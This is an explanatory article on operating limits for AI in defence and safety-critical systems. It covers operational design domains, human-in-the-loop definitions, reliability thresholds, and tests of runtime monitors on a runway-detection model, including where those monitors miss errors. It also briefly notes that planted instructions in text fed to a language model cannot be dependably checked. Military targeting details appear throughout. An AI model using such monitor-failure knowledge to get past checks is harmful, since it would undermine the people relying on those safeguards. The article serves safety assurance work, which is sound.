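# Operating limits and conditions of use for AI models in defence and safety-critical systems

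## What an operating limit is and who sets it

An operating limit is a stated rule about the conditions in which people may use an AI system, the performance it must reach, or the purposes it may serve. Such limits apply to small parts of a machine, such as the software that recognises vehicles in a drone's camera feed, and to large language models, which military staff can use to summarise intelligence, write software or plan an operation. People set them because an AI system that works well in one place can fail in another with little outward sign.

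An image classifier is a model that assigns each picture to one of several categories. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested one that sorts military vehicles into types such as trucks, armoured personnel carriers and self-propelled artillery. They used 289 vehicle images that they had cut from three public videos from Ukraine. The classifier was right 81% of the time on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. The researchers attributed the differences to the quality of the footage.

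TNO needed the classifier only as a test subject for another experiment and did not field it. But a commander who wants to put such a model on a drone has the same problem. The three scores average 71%, which does not match the classifier's performance on any of the three videos.

Before the first flight, the commander needs to know which vehicles the model can recognise and what it does with one that is not on its list. The commander also needs to know at what distance the model works, in what light and weather, and over what kind of ground, as well as how often it is wrong and whether the crew will notice. It must also be clear who decides to fire and whether any rule forbids the mission, however well the model performs. Suppliers answer some of these questions. The makers of ZIR, a Ukrainian targeting module for small attack drones, state that it recognises seven types of target at 150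 to 800 metres, depending on the target, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024). CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from a Washington think tank, reports that the range of such recognition systems averages 1 km in combat and reaches 2 km in optimal conditions. A data sheet therefore needs to give the conditions for any range it lists, because the second figure alone is twice the range that crews usually get.

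### Four kinds of limit

The first kind of limit covers operating conditions, meaning where, when and on what inputs a system may run. A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the full set of conditions in which it is designed to work safely. *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, notes that such constraints may be geospatial, temporal or functional. For example, a drone crew might be allowed to use a classifier only inside a marked area, only by day, or only to flag vehicles for a human analyst.

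Daylight can matter a great deal. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors that search drone images for missing people, using images degraded with simulated rain, smoke, dust and darkness. In rain, the detectors missed at most 11% of the people they had found in clear images on one of the two datasets. In low light, at about the level of a dim dusk, they missed all of them on both datasets. Of the 759 people in 300 real night images, only two were detected. Vinaykumar and Kamasani are high-school students and their study is small, but all three detectors failed in low light despite having quite different designs. Terrain can matter as well. CLARKE, a tool that assesses hurricane damage from drone images, performed weakly on images from Pennsylvania. *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) reports that the likely cause was its training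 data, which came from flat coasts and contained no mountains.

A reliability threshold is the highest failure rate, or the lowest measured performance, at which someone permits a use. A commander who required 80% accuracy would accept the TNO classifier on footage like the first and third videos and reject it on footage like the second. The threshold therefore means little until someone has specified the conditions. It also depends on which errors count. A search team cares most about recall, the share of the people present that the detector finds, because nothing shows the team that a person was missed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a frame in which the detector has failed looks just like a frame with nobody in it. A gunner may care more about false alarms. The UK Ministry of Defence wants performance targets for each operating context, and more confidence in the evidence where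 failure would do more harm.

Prohibited uses are purposes that a policy, licence, contract or law forbids, no matter how well the system performs. Anthropic, for example, refuses to let the US military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans, however accurate the models are.

The last kind is required human oversight. Such a rule permits a use only if a person selects the target, approves the strike, or watches and can stop it. This kind is separate from operating conditions because it constrains the crew and the chain of command, rather than light, range and terrain. It also has its own terms, which people use loosely.

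### In the loop, on the loop, and neither

A weapon has a human in the loop if a person must select or approve each target before the weapon attacks. It has a human on the loop if it can select and attack targets by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets with no human decision in between.

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) uses different terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* observed that "human in the loop" never appeared in an earlier version of the department's policy. The department's own definitions are in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The table sets them beside the common terms, and its first two rows follow the rough match proposed in Just Security's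 *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

| Common term | Nearest Pentagon term | Who selects the target | The operator's part after activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Semi-autonomous weapon system | The operator | May have none, once the operator has chosen |
| Human on the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | The weapon | Can intervene and end the attack |
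| Fully autonomous weapon | Autonomous weapon system | The weapon | None needed |

The Pentagon classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person selects the target, even when much of the rest is automated. Many Ukrainian attack drones have what the Kyiv Independent describes as "last-mile targeting", in which the pilot clicks on an object on the screen and the drone keeps flying at it even after jamming cuts the radio link. Nobody can call the drone back at that point, but it is still semi-autonomous because a person chose the object. A semi-autonomous weapon may also find, track and rank possible targets, as long as the operator chooses which one to attack.

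The operator may choose a group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, instead of a single target. Choosing a type of tank is too broad, because a drone told to attack any tank of a given model that it came across would select the targets itself. The U.S. Department of Defense would class that drone as autonomous.

The Pentagon counts operator-supervised weapons as a subset of autonomous ones, since the supervisor need not act for the attack to go ahead. A ban on "autonomous weapons" in the Pentagon's sense therefore covers weapons with a human on the loop, while a ban on weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely may not. The same machine can also fall into different rows, depending on how its crew uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone with an operator on the loop, but Just Security reports, from a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive,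 that in practice the operator makes the final decision on each target. In that case the crew's procedures set the limit, because the hardware could do more than they allow.

### Who sets a limit, and what each party knows

The developer makes the model, the integrator builds it into a product, and the deployer puts the product to use. The terms vary. The EU's AI Act mainly uses "provider" and "deployer", while Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, distinguish developers, integrators and users. In practice, one company may fill two of the roles.

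The developer knows the training data and the test results, and so has the best idea of where the model will fail. Alblas and colleagues warn that users of a third party's model may know little about its training data, which makes its weak points hard to find. But the developer usually lacks knowledge of the camera and aircraft the model will be used with, and of the war it will be used in.

Integrators know how the parts fit together, which matters because a model does nothing on its own. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a contemporary AI system as one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects them with any other components. An integrator who shrinks the camera image before it reaches the model may change the distance at which the model can recognise a truck, so the developer's measurement may no longer hold. Müller and colleagues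 describe the integrator as a go-between who tells developers how people will use the system and tells users what its output means. They complain that after an accident people tend to blame "design faults" or "user error" and overlook the integrator. They write about AI that advises governments on whether to go to war, but the same gap between developer and user exists in a drone that uses somebody else's classifier.

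The deployer knows the mission's terrain, the weather, the enemy's camouflage, and how the consequences of a miss compare with those of not flying. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, from a Georgetown University research centre, therefore recommends that commanders themselves set the time, place and context in which their forces may use AI decision aids, and prepare to adjust these settings as conditions and tolerance for risk change. Commanders have more freedom to tighten limits than to loosen them. The U.S. Department of Defense requires them to use autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in ways consistent with the weapons' design, testing, certification and approval. When a force buys a robot or autonomous vehicle built for civilian use, the UK Ministry of Defence requires someone to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the makers had in mind and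 those of military service, and to test the AI for any loss of performance.

A regulator deals with many suppliers and can make them all take the same test, so their results can be compared. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scored their three detectors with a single evaluation program because figures from three vendors' own programs are not comparable, and a buyer cannot tell that they aren't. However, a regulator knows less about the model than its developer does, and less about the day's mission than the commander does.

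The legislature knows least about any particular system, so it is badly placed to choose, for example, the maximum range of a classifier. But it has the authority to bind every developer and deployer at once, and it may know better than the others what the public will accept. It is therefore much better placed to decide questions such as whether the state may track its citizens.

### Why a general-purpose model is harder to bound

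Some military software does one thing. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tool that works out from an image which areas an observer at a given point, such as a sniper, can see. Testers know the tool's inputs and what it should output, and they can list the conditions likely to cause trouble and try them. Users have little temptation to ask the tool for anything else. Testing is still not easy. The same paper warns that a model trained to spot flooded buildings in Houston might do poorly on images of Germany or Russia, though that limit is simple enough to state in one line.

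A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can be used for many tasks, so the list of conditions for its use is open-ended. Probasco and colleagues describe early products that vendors presented as all-purpose assistants for officers. Officers would use a single chat window to identify enemy units, look up facts about a country, analyse intelligence, generate courses of action and send commands to an uncrewed vehicle. Each task can fail in its own ways and has its own tolerable error rate. The window looks the same for all of them, and conversation in plain language encourages officers to treat the system as a colleague. Unless someone marks which tasks have passed testing, operators are likely to use the system for tasks that have not.

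Errors are also harder to see in advice about an enemy's intentions than in the labels software gives to objects. A crew can check whether a vehicle labelled as a tank is really a truck, but wrong advice may sound as plausible as right advice. Müller and colleagues note that after a decision to start a war, nobody can learn what would have happened otherwise. This makes it hard to count failures and so to measure a failure rate.

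Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, concludes that assessors should assess each intended use of a general model separately. Without a defined operating envelope, the model's risk cannot feasibly be assessed because it has too many possible applications. She compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Models have improved enormously since she wrote, but improvement mostly adds to the tasks that people will try, and so to the number of assessments needed.

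Her remedy does leave much of the work to the integrator and the deployer, who can restrict a general model to one task. TNO did this with its vehicle classifier, a general model that relates images to text. The researchers gave it a list of vehicle categories without training it further for the task. Because the model then had only one task, they could measure its performance video by video and find the 45%.

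### "Does not work here" and "must not be used for this"

An operating limit may exist because the system does not work reliably in certain conditions, or because nobody should use it for a particular purpose, even if it works.

Anthropic keeps two uses out of its Pentagon contracts, a position that led to a court case. Its chief executive explained both exclusions in February 2026 in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). His argument against fully autonomous weapons is mainly about engineering. He writes that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and the company offered to help with research to improve their reliability. His objection to mass domestic surveillance is about democracy. The government can already buy records of Americans'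 movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a capable model could assemble them into a picture of any person's life, so this objection becomes stronger as models improve.

One way to classify a limit is to ask whether a good enough test result would remove it. If it would, the limit is a claim about performance, and test engineers can argue over it with data. They will also have to weigh what would be lost by not using the system. The U.S. Department of Defense states that minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission's objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk by never engaging a target. If no test result would remove the limit, it is for lawyers, voters and legislators to argue over, and accuracy figures are irrelevant.

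Real limits often mix the two. Amodei adds that fully autonomous weapons need oversight and guardrails that do not yet exist, which is partly a concern about the model and partly about the institutions around it. A more reliable model would address only the first concern, so the wording of the limit matters. If a supplier's contract gives "not reliable enough" as the only reason for a restriction, the customer has good grounds to ask for it to be lifted once the model tests well.

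## Defining the conditions an AI system may operate in, and detecting when it leaves them

Engineers have more practice writing limits on operating conditions than any other kind of limit, mostly from work on cars. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*, trace the operational design domain (ODD) to J3016, the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard for levels of driving automation. J3016's definition of an ODD covers weather, geography, time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent.

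The European Union Aviation Safety Agency later adapted this definition for aircraft. It applies the ODD to the AI component inside a larger system, while carmakers apply it to the whole driving system. A component's conditions therefore include the form in which data reaches it. For example, fog and distance affect a camera model only through the pixels it receives.

### What the driving standards list

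*Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020) sorts driving conditions into three groups. The British Standards Institution (BSI) published it as PAS 1883. The sample limits below come from its annex, which covers an invented road system and a real off-road trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park.

| Group | What it covers | Sample limit |
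|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types and surfaces, lanes, signs, junctions, bridges, tunnels, roadworks | At least two lanes, each at least 3.7 m wide |
| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, smoke, light, radio and satellite links | Rain up to 10 mm an hour |
| Dynamic elements | Other traffic, pedestrians, animals, the vehicle's own speed | Pedestrians, animals and non-motorised traffic |

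Khastgir suggests numerical bands so that everyone means the same thing by "heavy rain". Light rain is less than 2.5 mm an hour, heavy rain is 7.6 to 50 mm, and a cloudburst is more than 100 mm. Daytime means more than 2,000 lux of light, and night means less than 1 lux. Snowfall is hard to measure, so observers grade it by visibility, and heavy snow means they can see less than 500 m. Rain varies over seconds and tens of metres, so a developer must also state the period and area over which a rainfall figure is averaged.

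Vague limits commit the developer to more than precise ones do. A developer who names a broad attribute must meet everything under it, so allowing "rain" without qualification means promising that the car can handle a cloudburst. Limits can also depend on one another, so a car might have a top speed of 70 mph in the dry but 40 mph in rain. Khastgir notes that such dependencies tend to get lost in a checklist but can be stated in written rules.

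ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, is the international standard that grew out of this work. It keeps the three groups and adds entries such as air temperature. BSI (2025) has since rewritten PAS 1883 as a guide to using it. ISO 34503 also distinguishes the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the real conditions in which somebody wants to use the system, and from the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the system at a given moment. An airline's target domain might be all its airports in all weathers, while its landing software's ODD covers only clear days. For a force that buys a civilian robot, the gap between the target domain and the ODD is much the same as the "military delta" that the UK Ministry of Defence asks its staff to identify.

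According to ISO, no practical operational design domain (ODD) will cover everything that happens in the target domain, so designers must plan for the system to leave its ODD. Neither document explains how to monitor the conditions, although Khastgir requires the vehicle to monitor them.

### From the approach path to the pixels

Cappi and colleagues, who include engineers from Airbus and the French defence procurement agency, worked through an ODD for a system that helps an aircraft land by camera. A detector draws a box around the runway in the image, another component finds the runway's four corners, and geometry then gives the aircraft's position. Their work concentrates on the detector. Two years later, an overlapping team revised the ODD in *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026). Both papers use LARD, a set of runway images.

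| Condition | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 to 5,600 m) from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the start of the runway |
| Angle of descent path | 2.2° to 3.8° | 1.8° to 5.2° |
| Sideways angle from centreline | Up to 4° | Up to 3° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° | −15° to 5° |
| Roll (bank) | Up to 10° | Up to 30° far out, 10° close in |
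| Yaw (nose left or right) | Up to 10° | Up to 24° far out, 18.5° close in |
| Runway | Striped threshold marking; fully in view; aircraft lined up with only one runway | Striped threshold marking; airports may have several runways |
| Weather and light | Clear daylight | Good weather, by day |

These limits have different origins. The landing angles follow from aviation practice. The restriction to one runway exists because a detector has no way to determine which of two parallel runways the aircraft should land on. Bougacha and colleagues dropped this restriction because airports with two or more runways handle 80% of commercial air traffic. The restriction to clear daylight arose because Cappi and colleagues made their training images with Google Earth Studio, which could not render bad weather or a realistic night. A deployer who reads "clear daylight only" therefore cannot tell whether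 the model fails in fog or was never tested in it. A good ODD would record the reason for each limit.

The next job is to turn conditions in the air into properties of the image. Geometry does part of it. A camera places a point that lies *X* metres to the side and *Z* metres ahead at a distance *x* from the centre of the picture, where

*x* = *f* · *X* / *Z*

and *f* is the focal length in pixels. The images in LARD 2.0 are 1,024 pixels wide and cover 60 degrees, which makes *f* about 887. A runway 45 m wide therefore spans about 143 pixels at 280 m but only 7 pixels at 6,000 m. If an aircraft on the centreline turns its nose 24 degrees, the runway moves about 395 pixels from the middle of the picture, which leaves it 117 pixels from the edge.

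The distance limit becomes a minimum runway size in pixels, and the yaw limit becomes a rule about where in the image the runway can appear. If an integrator halves the image resolution, only 3 or 4 pixels of runway remain at maximum range, even though the aircraft is still inside the system's operational design domain (ODD).

Weather and light are expressed as ranges of brightness and contrast. The distribution within those ranges also matters, because the usual weather in Montreal differs from that in Toulouse.

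Cappi and colleagues also list what a person looks for when identifying a runway in an image. Some features are essential, such as the four-sided outline and the main markings. Others, such as a control tower or tyre marks, help but may be missing. The colour of the surrounding grass should make no difference. Engineers can compare this list with the output of tools that show which parts of an image influenced the model. If the model found the runway by the colour of the grass, it has learned a bias and needs retraining. A further list covers signs of a mistake, such as cars and a central barrier, which show that the "runway" is a motorway.

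Finally, the engineers require that the images come from a suitable source, cover the whole ODD, match the expected distribution and carry accurate labels. Cappi and colleagues checked the LARD images against several of these requirements. Nearly all the runways were large enough for a person to see, but few images showed them close up. They deferred the question of whether synthetic images are a fair substitute for real ones.

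In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) then compared each training image's recorded position and angles with the 2024 ranges. Only 7,868 of the 12,212 images (64%) were within those ranges, yet the dataset had been used to illustrate compliance with an ODD. This is a good argument for having someone other than the dataset's makers run the check.

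An operational design domain (ODD) can list the correct ranges and still omit a condition that affects performance. Bougacha and colleagues rendered the same set of landing approaches with five image sources, including the flight simulator X-Plane. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on those images but poorly on the other four sources. The distances, angles and weather were the same, so the difference lay in textures and rendering, which the ODD does not include.

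A model can also retain some ability outside its ODD. Bougacha and colleagues defined a band just outside the ODD, in which at least one condition exceeds its range but stays within twice the limit. A detector not trained to find runways in this band still found 4,632 of 8,178, while one trained to find them found 7,808. Inside the ODD, the second detector scored lower, at 0.63 against 0.70, on a scale that combines missed runways with false detections. Much of that gap arose because the scoring counted runways found just outside the ODD as false detections. When the researchers gave credit for those runways, the two detectors scored almost the same. Setting the boundary therefore partly means deciding which runways the system should report.

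### Deriving the conditions from data

Setting a separate range for each condition doesn't account for how conditions combine. The 2024 version allows a 10-degree bank at every distance, although banking is more dangerous near the ground. The 2026 version addresses this by splitting the approach into three segments. Experts can do that for two conditions, but not for a dozen that all affect one another.

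Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, build the ODD from records of past operation instead. Each recorded state is a point in a space with one axis per condition. The method places a smooth bump, called a kernel, on every point:

αᵢ(*x*) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((*x*ₖ − *x*ᵢₖ) / *w*ᵢₖ)²)

Here *x* is the state to be judged, *x*ᵢ is a recorded state, *k* runs over the conditions and *w* is the width of the bump. The value is 1 at the recorded state and falls towards 0 further away. The bumps combine into one score, the affinity:

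α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) (1 − α₂(*x*)) … (1 − α_N(*x*))

If a state lies halfway between two records and each contributes 0.5, its affinity is 0.75. A state counts as inside the operational design domain (ODD) if its affinity reaches a threshold.

The widths and the threshold also come from the data. Where records are dense, the bumps are wide enough to bridge the usual gap between neighbours. An isolated record gets a narrow bump, so that a single odd flight does not make a large region count as permitted. To set the threshold, engineers hold back some of the records and choose what share of similar states they are willing to exclude by mistake, for example 10%. If they also have examples of forbidden states, the algorithm shrinks the most influential bumps until every such example scores below a fixed cap.

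Christensen and colleagues tested this on software that helps aircraft avoid collisions, for which the true ODD was already known. They used 622,110 observed states for the vertical part, which handles climbing and descending, and 385,925 for the horizontal part, which handles turning, then judged a million test states for each. More than 99% of the states that the method accepted were inside the ODD. But with the threshold set to wrongly exclude 10% of permitted states, it recognised only 59% of them for the vertical part and 46% for the horizontal part. The 10% applies to states like those in the records, and the test included many permitted states that no recorded flight had come near.

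The method therefore produces a cautious ODD, which is usually better than one that is too permissive. A simpler approach, the convex hull, draws the tightest outline without dents around all the data, so it includes any hole in the middle. In a further test with a forbidden region, the hull wrongly accepted 55% of the forbidden states. The kernel method accepted 4%, and 0.6% once it had examples from the region.

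A bigger problem is that common conditions are not necessarily safe. If pilots often land in a dangerous crosswind, the method includes that crosswind in the ODD. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as one piece of evidence to consider alongside expert judgement. For an armed force, the method would also draw the boundary around conditions in training areas, where most of the force's records come from.

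In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) use the example of a car that parks itself. They start with a hazard, such as hitting a hidden pedestrian, and work back through its causes to measurable conditions, including fog, rain, light, the angle of the sun and speed. A decision tree, which learns a series of yes-or-no splits from examples, then adjusts the boundaries of these conditions using simulated drives.

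Starting from hazards is a sound way to choose which conditions to list, but a person needs to check the learned boundaries because they can contradict each other. One published rule puts the car outside its ODD above 43.79 km/h. Another, with the same limits on light, fog and sun, puts it inside above 56.64 km/h if rain stays below a set level. Both rules apply at 60 km/h in light rain, so the car is classed as both outside and inside its ODD.

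### Writing limits that software can check

Such a contradiction is easier to catch if a computer can read the ODD. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote the ISO 34503 categories in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. Their template gives each condition a type, a permitted range and sometimes a default value. Lane width, for example, must be between 2.7 and 3.2 m. The direction of travel has no default, so anyone who fills in the template has to choose left or right.

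As a test, Skoglund and colleagues set a maximum speed limit of 30 and entered 31. The program did not produce the file and reported the value and the rule it broke. They also judged their work against eight criteria of their own and considered five met and three partly met: readability for human reviewers, the management of safety requirements, and support for running tests.

A runway version could reject a distance of 6,500 m and tie the permitted bank angle to the distance. This would prevent many clerical errors, and test software could use the same file to choose test cases. But Pkl checks only that the document follows its template, not whether 30 is a safe speed or whether the vehicle is currently doing 45.

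An ODD must also specify how to treat conditions that nobody listed. Skoglund and colleagues use a restrictive ODD, which includes only the conditions it names, whereas a permissive ODD includes everything except the conditions it names. If a runway ODD never mentions smoke, then smoke is outside the restrictive version but inside the permissive one. The restrictive form is a much safer default on a battlefield, where many unexpected conditions can arise.

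### Three kinds of runtime monitor

Once the limits are defined, a runtime monitor has to detect when the system leaves them. Dario and colleagues sorted these monitors into three types and built a simple example of each for the runway detector.

An operational design domain (ODD) monitor checks whether the operating conditions are permitted. The one in this test compares the aircraft's position and angles with the six ranges in the 2024 version of the ODD. It consists of plain rules, so engineers can verify it by ordinary means. It misses any condition it has no sensor for, which in this test included weather, and every mistake the detector makes in permitted conditions.

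Using a monitor here is also somewhat circular, because it needs to know where the aircraft is relative to the runway, which is what the camera system exists to work out. Dario and colleagues assume that satellite navigation and motion sensors would supply this position. A rough position may be enough for the monitor even if it is not enough for landing, but an enemy who jams satellite navigation would also disable the monitor.

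An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs unlike the training data. The monitor in the example computes four numbers from each image: brightness, colour saturation, the variety of pixel values and the amount of edges. It rejects the image if any of them falls at the extreme ends of its range in the training set, such as the outermost 1%. It does not identify what the image shows, so an evenly lit motorway could pass. It can also reject images that the detector would have handled well.

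An out-of-model-scope monitor checks for signs that the model itself is going wrong, using the numbers in the detector's last layer before the output. During training, engineers collect these numbers from correct detections, sort them into groups and record the range of each group. In use, the monitor rejects a detection whose numbers fall outside every group's range. Its weakness is that it depends on the model it checks, so whatever causes the detector to make errors may also distort the numbers the monitor uses.

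### What a stricter monitor costs

Dario and colleagues tested all three on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were new to the detector. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, drew a false box, or drew a box that matched the true outline too loosely. With no monitor, 202 of every 1,000 images were wrong. The table gives their results per 1,000 images. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the errors missed by the number of images that got through.

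| Monitors in use | Errors caught | Errors missed | Good results rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 46 | 156 | 159 | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 41 | 161 | 150 | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 40 | 162 | 66 | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 74 | 127 | 203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement each other, since together they catch almost half the errors. But with all three running, the system rejects 41% of its images and is wrong on the rest nearly as often as before. Adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two catches 23 more errors but rejects 108 more good results, and the accepted results become no more reliable. If a monitor rejected images at random, about 20% of its rejections would be errors. The figure is 22% for the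 ODD monitor and 38% for the out-of-model-scope monitor.

The researchers' measure slightly understates the ODD monitor's performance because it counts some correct reports against it. An aircraft outside the approach cone is outside its limits even if the detector finds the runway, and the monitor is right to report that. The low figure does show that the boundary of this ODD is a poor guide to where the detector fails. Either some of the limits are too tight or the ODD leaves out the conditions that cause most of the errors.

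The researchers added brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur to the images at three strengths. They did not change the recorded positions, so the ODD monitor could not detect the degradation. In the heaviest fog, the detector was wrong on 29.3% of images. The out-of-distribution monitor caught nearly all of these errors, missing only those on 1.2% of images. It also rejected another 66.6% of all images, on which the detector was correct, so only about one image in twenty got through. Rejecting this many images may be appropriate for a landing in thick fog.

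Light fog was harder for the monitor. The detector was wrong on 24.2% of images, and the monitor rejected 40% of all images. Of the images it accepted, 25.5% were wrong, slightly more than without the monitor. The four numbers the monitor computes change with fog, but in light fog they do not distinguish the images the detector gets wrong from those it gets right.

The out-of-model-scope monitor did badly under the heaviest noise, where it would have been most useful. The detector was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor caught 4.7%. This may be largely because the monitor examines the numbers behind each box the detector draws, so it has little to examine when the detector draws none.

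Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors reject too many good results for use in safety-critical systems. Some of these rejections might be avoidable. They judged each image separately, but a real approach produces a long run of images, so a designer could require several rejections in a row before raising an alarm. That would remove isolated false alarms but delay warnings. It would not help much with fog, which affects every image in the run. The number of missed errors that is tolerable depends on the reliability threshold, so it makes little sense to choose a monitor's settings before someone has chosen that threshold.

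### What the system should do outside its limits

Khastgir says that when conditions are about to leave the ODD, an automated car can ask the driver to take over, switch to a reduced mode such as a lower speed, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre, which ends with the vehicle stable and stopped. Asking the driver is an option for Level 3 systems, in which the car drives but a person must be ready to step in. For simpler driver aids, the best measure is to prevent the driver from switching them on outside the ODD.

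ISO gives the system more responsibility than Khastgir does. Khastgir allows either the user or the system to perform the minimal risk manoeuvre, while ISO's definition mentions only the system. ISO also calls for tests both inside and outside the ODD, because an untested fallback may not work.

An aircraft cannot stop and wait, and the closest it can come is a go-around, in which it abandons the landing, climbs and tries again or diverts. The other choice is to hand control to the pilot, and the time available for that depends on when the alarm comes. An airliner on approach covers roughly 70 m a second. If the system leaves its operating conditions 6,000 m from the runway, about 86 seconds remain before the aircraft gets there, compared with four seconds at 280 m.

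Cappi and colleagues justify camera-based landing partly by the prospect of flights with one pilot, who may be unable to manage every task during the landing. A system that hands over control in difficult conditions returns work to that pilot when it is hardest to manage. If the design relies on a handover, the operating limits should include the pilot's workload and reaction time.

In Christensen and colleagues' method, the affinity score falls gradually as conditions move away from the recorded ones, so a designer can set a warning level before the hard limit. For example, the system might caution the pilot at one score and start an automatic go-around at a lower one.

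In war, an opponent has a reason to push an AI system outside its operational design domain (ODD). Smoke or jamming can do this to a drone, and a drone that always stops operating at that point is easy to defeat. Choosing a fallback for each function separately is better than letting the drone carry on as before. The drone may then lose permission to attack but keep the ability to fly home.

### Can an ODD bound a language model?

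Khlaaf recommends assessing each use of a general-purpose model separately, and proposes extending the operational design domain (ODD) to do this. She replaces the roads and weather of a driving ODD with five categories: the application, the users, the "vector" (the routes by which data and people reach the system), the protected characteristics of people it may affect, and assets such as data or money. Assessors list the hazards in each category and rate them by severity and likelihood. She leaves open how to find the likelihood, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

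The runway ODD sets a demanding standard for comparison because sensors can measure most of its conditions without the model, its limits are numbers, and geometry connects the conditions to the image. If a headquarters wanted a language model to extract vehicle sightings from patrol reports, the ODD might look like this.

| Attribute | Possible limit | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Analysts in one intelligence cell | Login |
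| Source of the text | The unit's own report database | Access permissions |
| Length | Up to 3,000 words | Word count |
| Language | English | Language detector, with some errors |
| Task | Fill in place, time, vehicle type and number | Fixed instructions and a fixed form, with no free chat |
| Connections | No access to other systems | Network settings |
| Subject | Ground vehicles | Probably another model |
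| Honesty of the text | No deception or planted instructions | No dependable check |

Ordinary software can enforce most of the list, and together these limits prevent much of what could go wrong. They come largely from Khlaaf's application, user and vector categories. Her other two categories, protected characteristics and assets, help an assessor identify who or what might be harmed. They belong in the risk assessment rather than the operating limits, because no monitor can test whether a patrol report lies "within" them.

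Limits are hard to define for the meaning of a text. Two reports can have the same source, length and language, while one describes tanks and the other describes tanks that a villager heard about from a cousin. An aircraft at 3.1 nautical miles can be slightly outside a distance limit, but there is no comparable scale for meaning. Testers can measure how accuracy changes with length or language, but they have no formula for calculating difficulty from those attributes, as they do for calculating an aircraft's size in pixels from its distance.

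A second model could judge whether each report is on the permitted subject, but it would make mistakes of its own. Someone would also have to define the conditions in which it works, known as its operational design domain (ODD). Christensen and colleagues left neural networks out of their comparison because a learned detector would need an ODD too. Such a filter can still be worth having, provided that nobody assumes it is as reliable as the word count.

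The fallback is easier at the headquarters than in flight, because a report that fails a check can go to an analyst, who reads it in the usual way. False alarms only add some reading time, so the headquarters can use strict checks.

All of this depends on the fixed form. If officers get an open chat window instead, the ODD loses its task and subject rows and specifies only who may log in, what text they may use and what the model can connect to. Khlaaf's extension can therefore bound a particular deployment only to the extent that the deployer limits what the model can be used for.

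## Setting a reliability threshold and showing that it is met

An AI system can fail even when every operating condition is within its limits. In Dario and colleagues' test, about three-quarters of the runway detector's errors occurred inside the ODD. Somebody has to decide how many such failures are acceptable and collect evidence that the system has no more. Engineers in aviation and industrial safety have long done both, starting from the harm a failure would cause.

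### How severity sets the number

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large passenger aircraft, classifies failures by their effects and links each class to a probability.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 10⁻³ |
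| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to be relied on, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ |

The last figure means one failure in a billion flight hours. It goes back to British officials who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of that rate.

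Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition rests on a rough accident rate and a round guess that an aircraft has one hundred such conditions. The FAA keeps the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, but it does not rely on the number alone. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophe, and it does not accept a calculated 10⁻⁹ as sufficient if experience indicates that the failure can occur.

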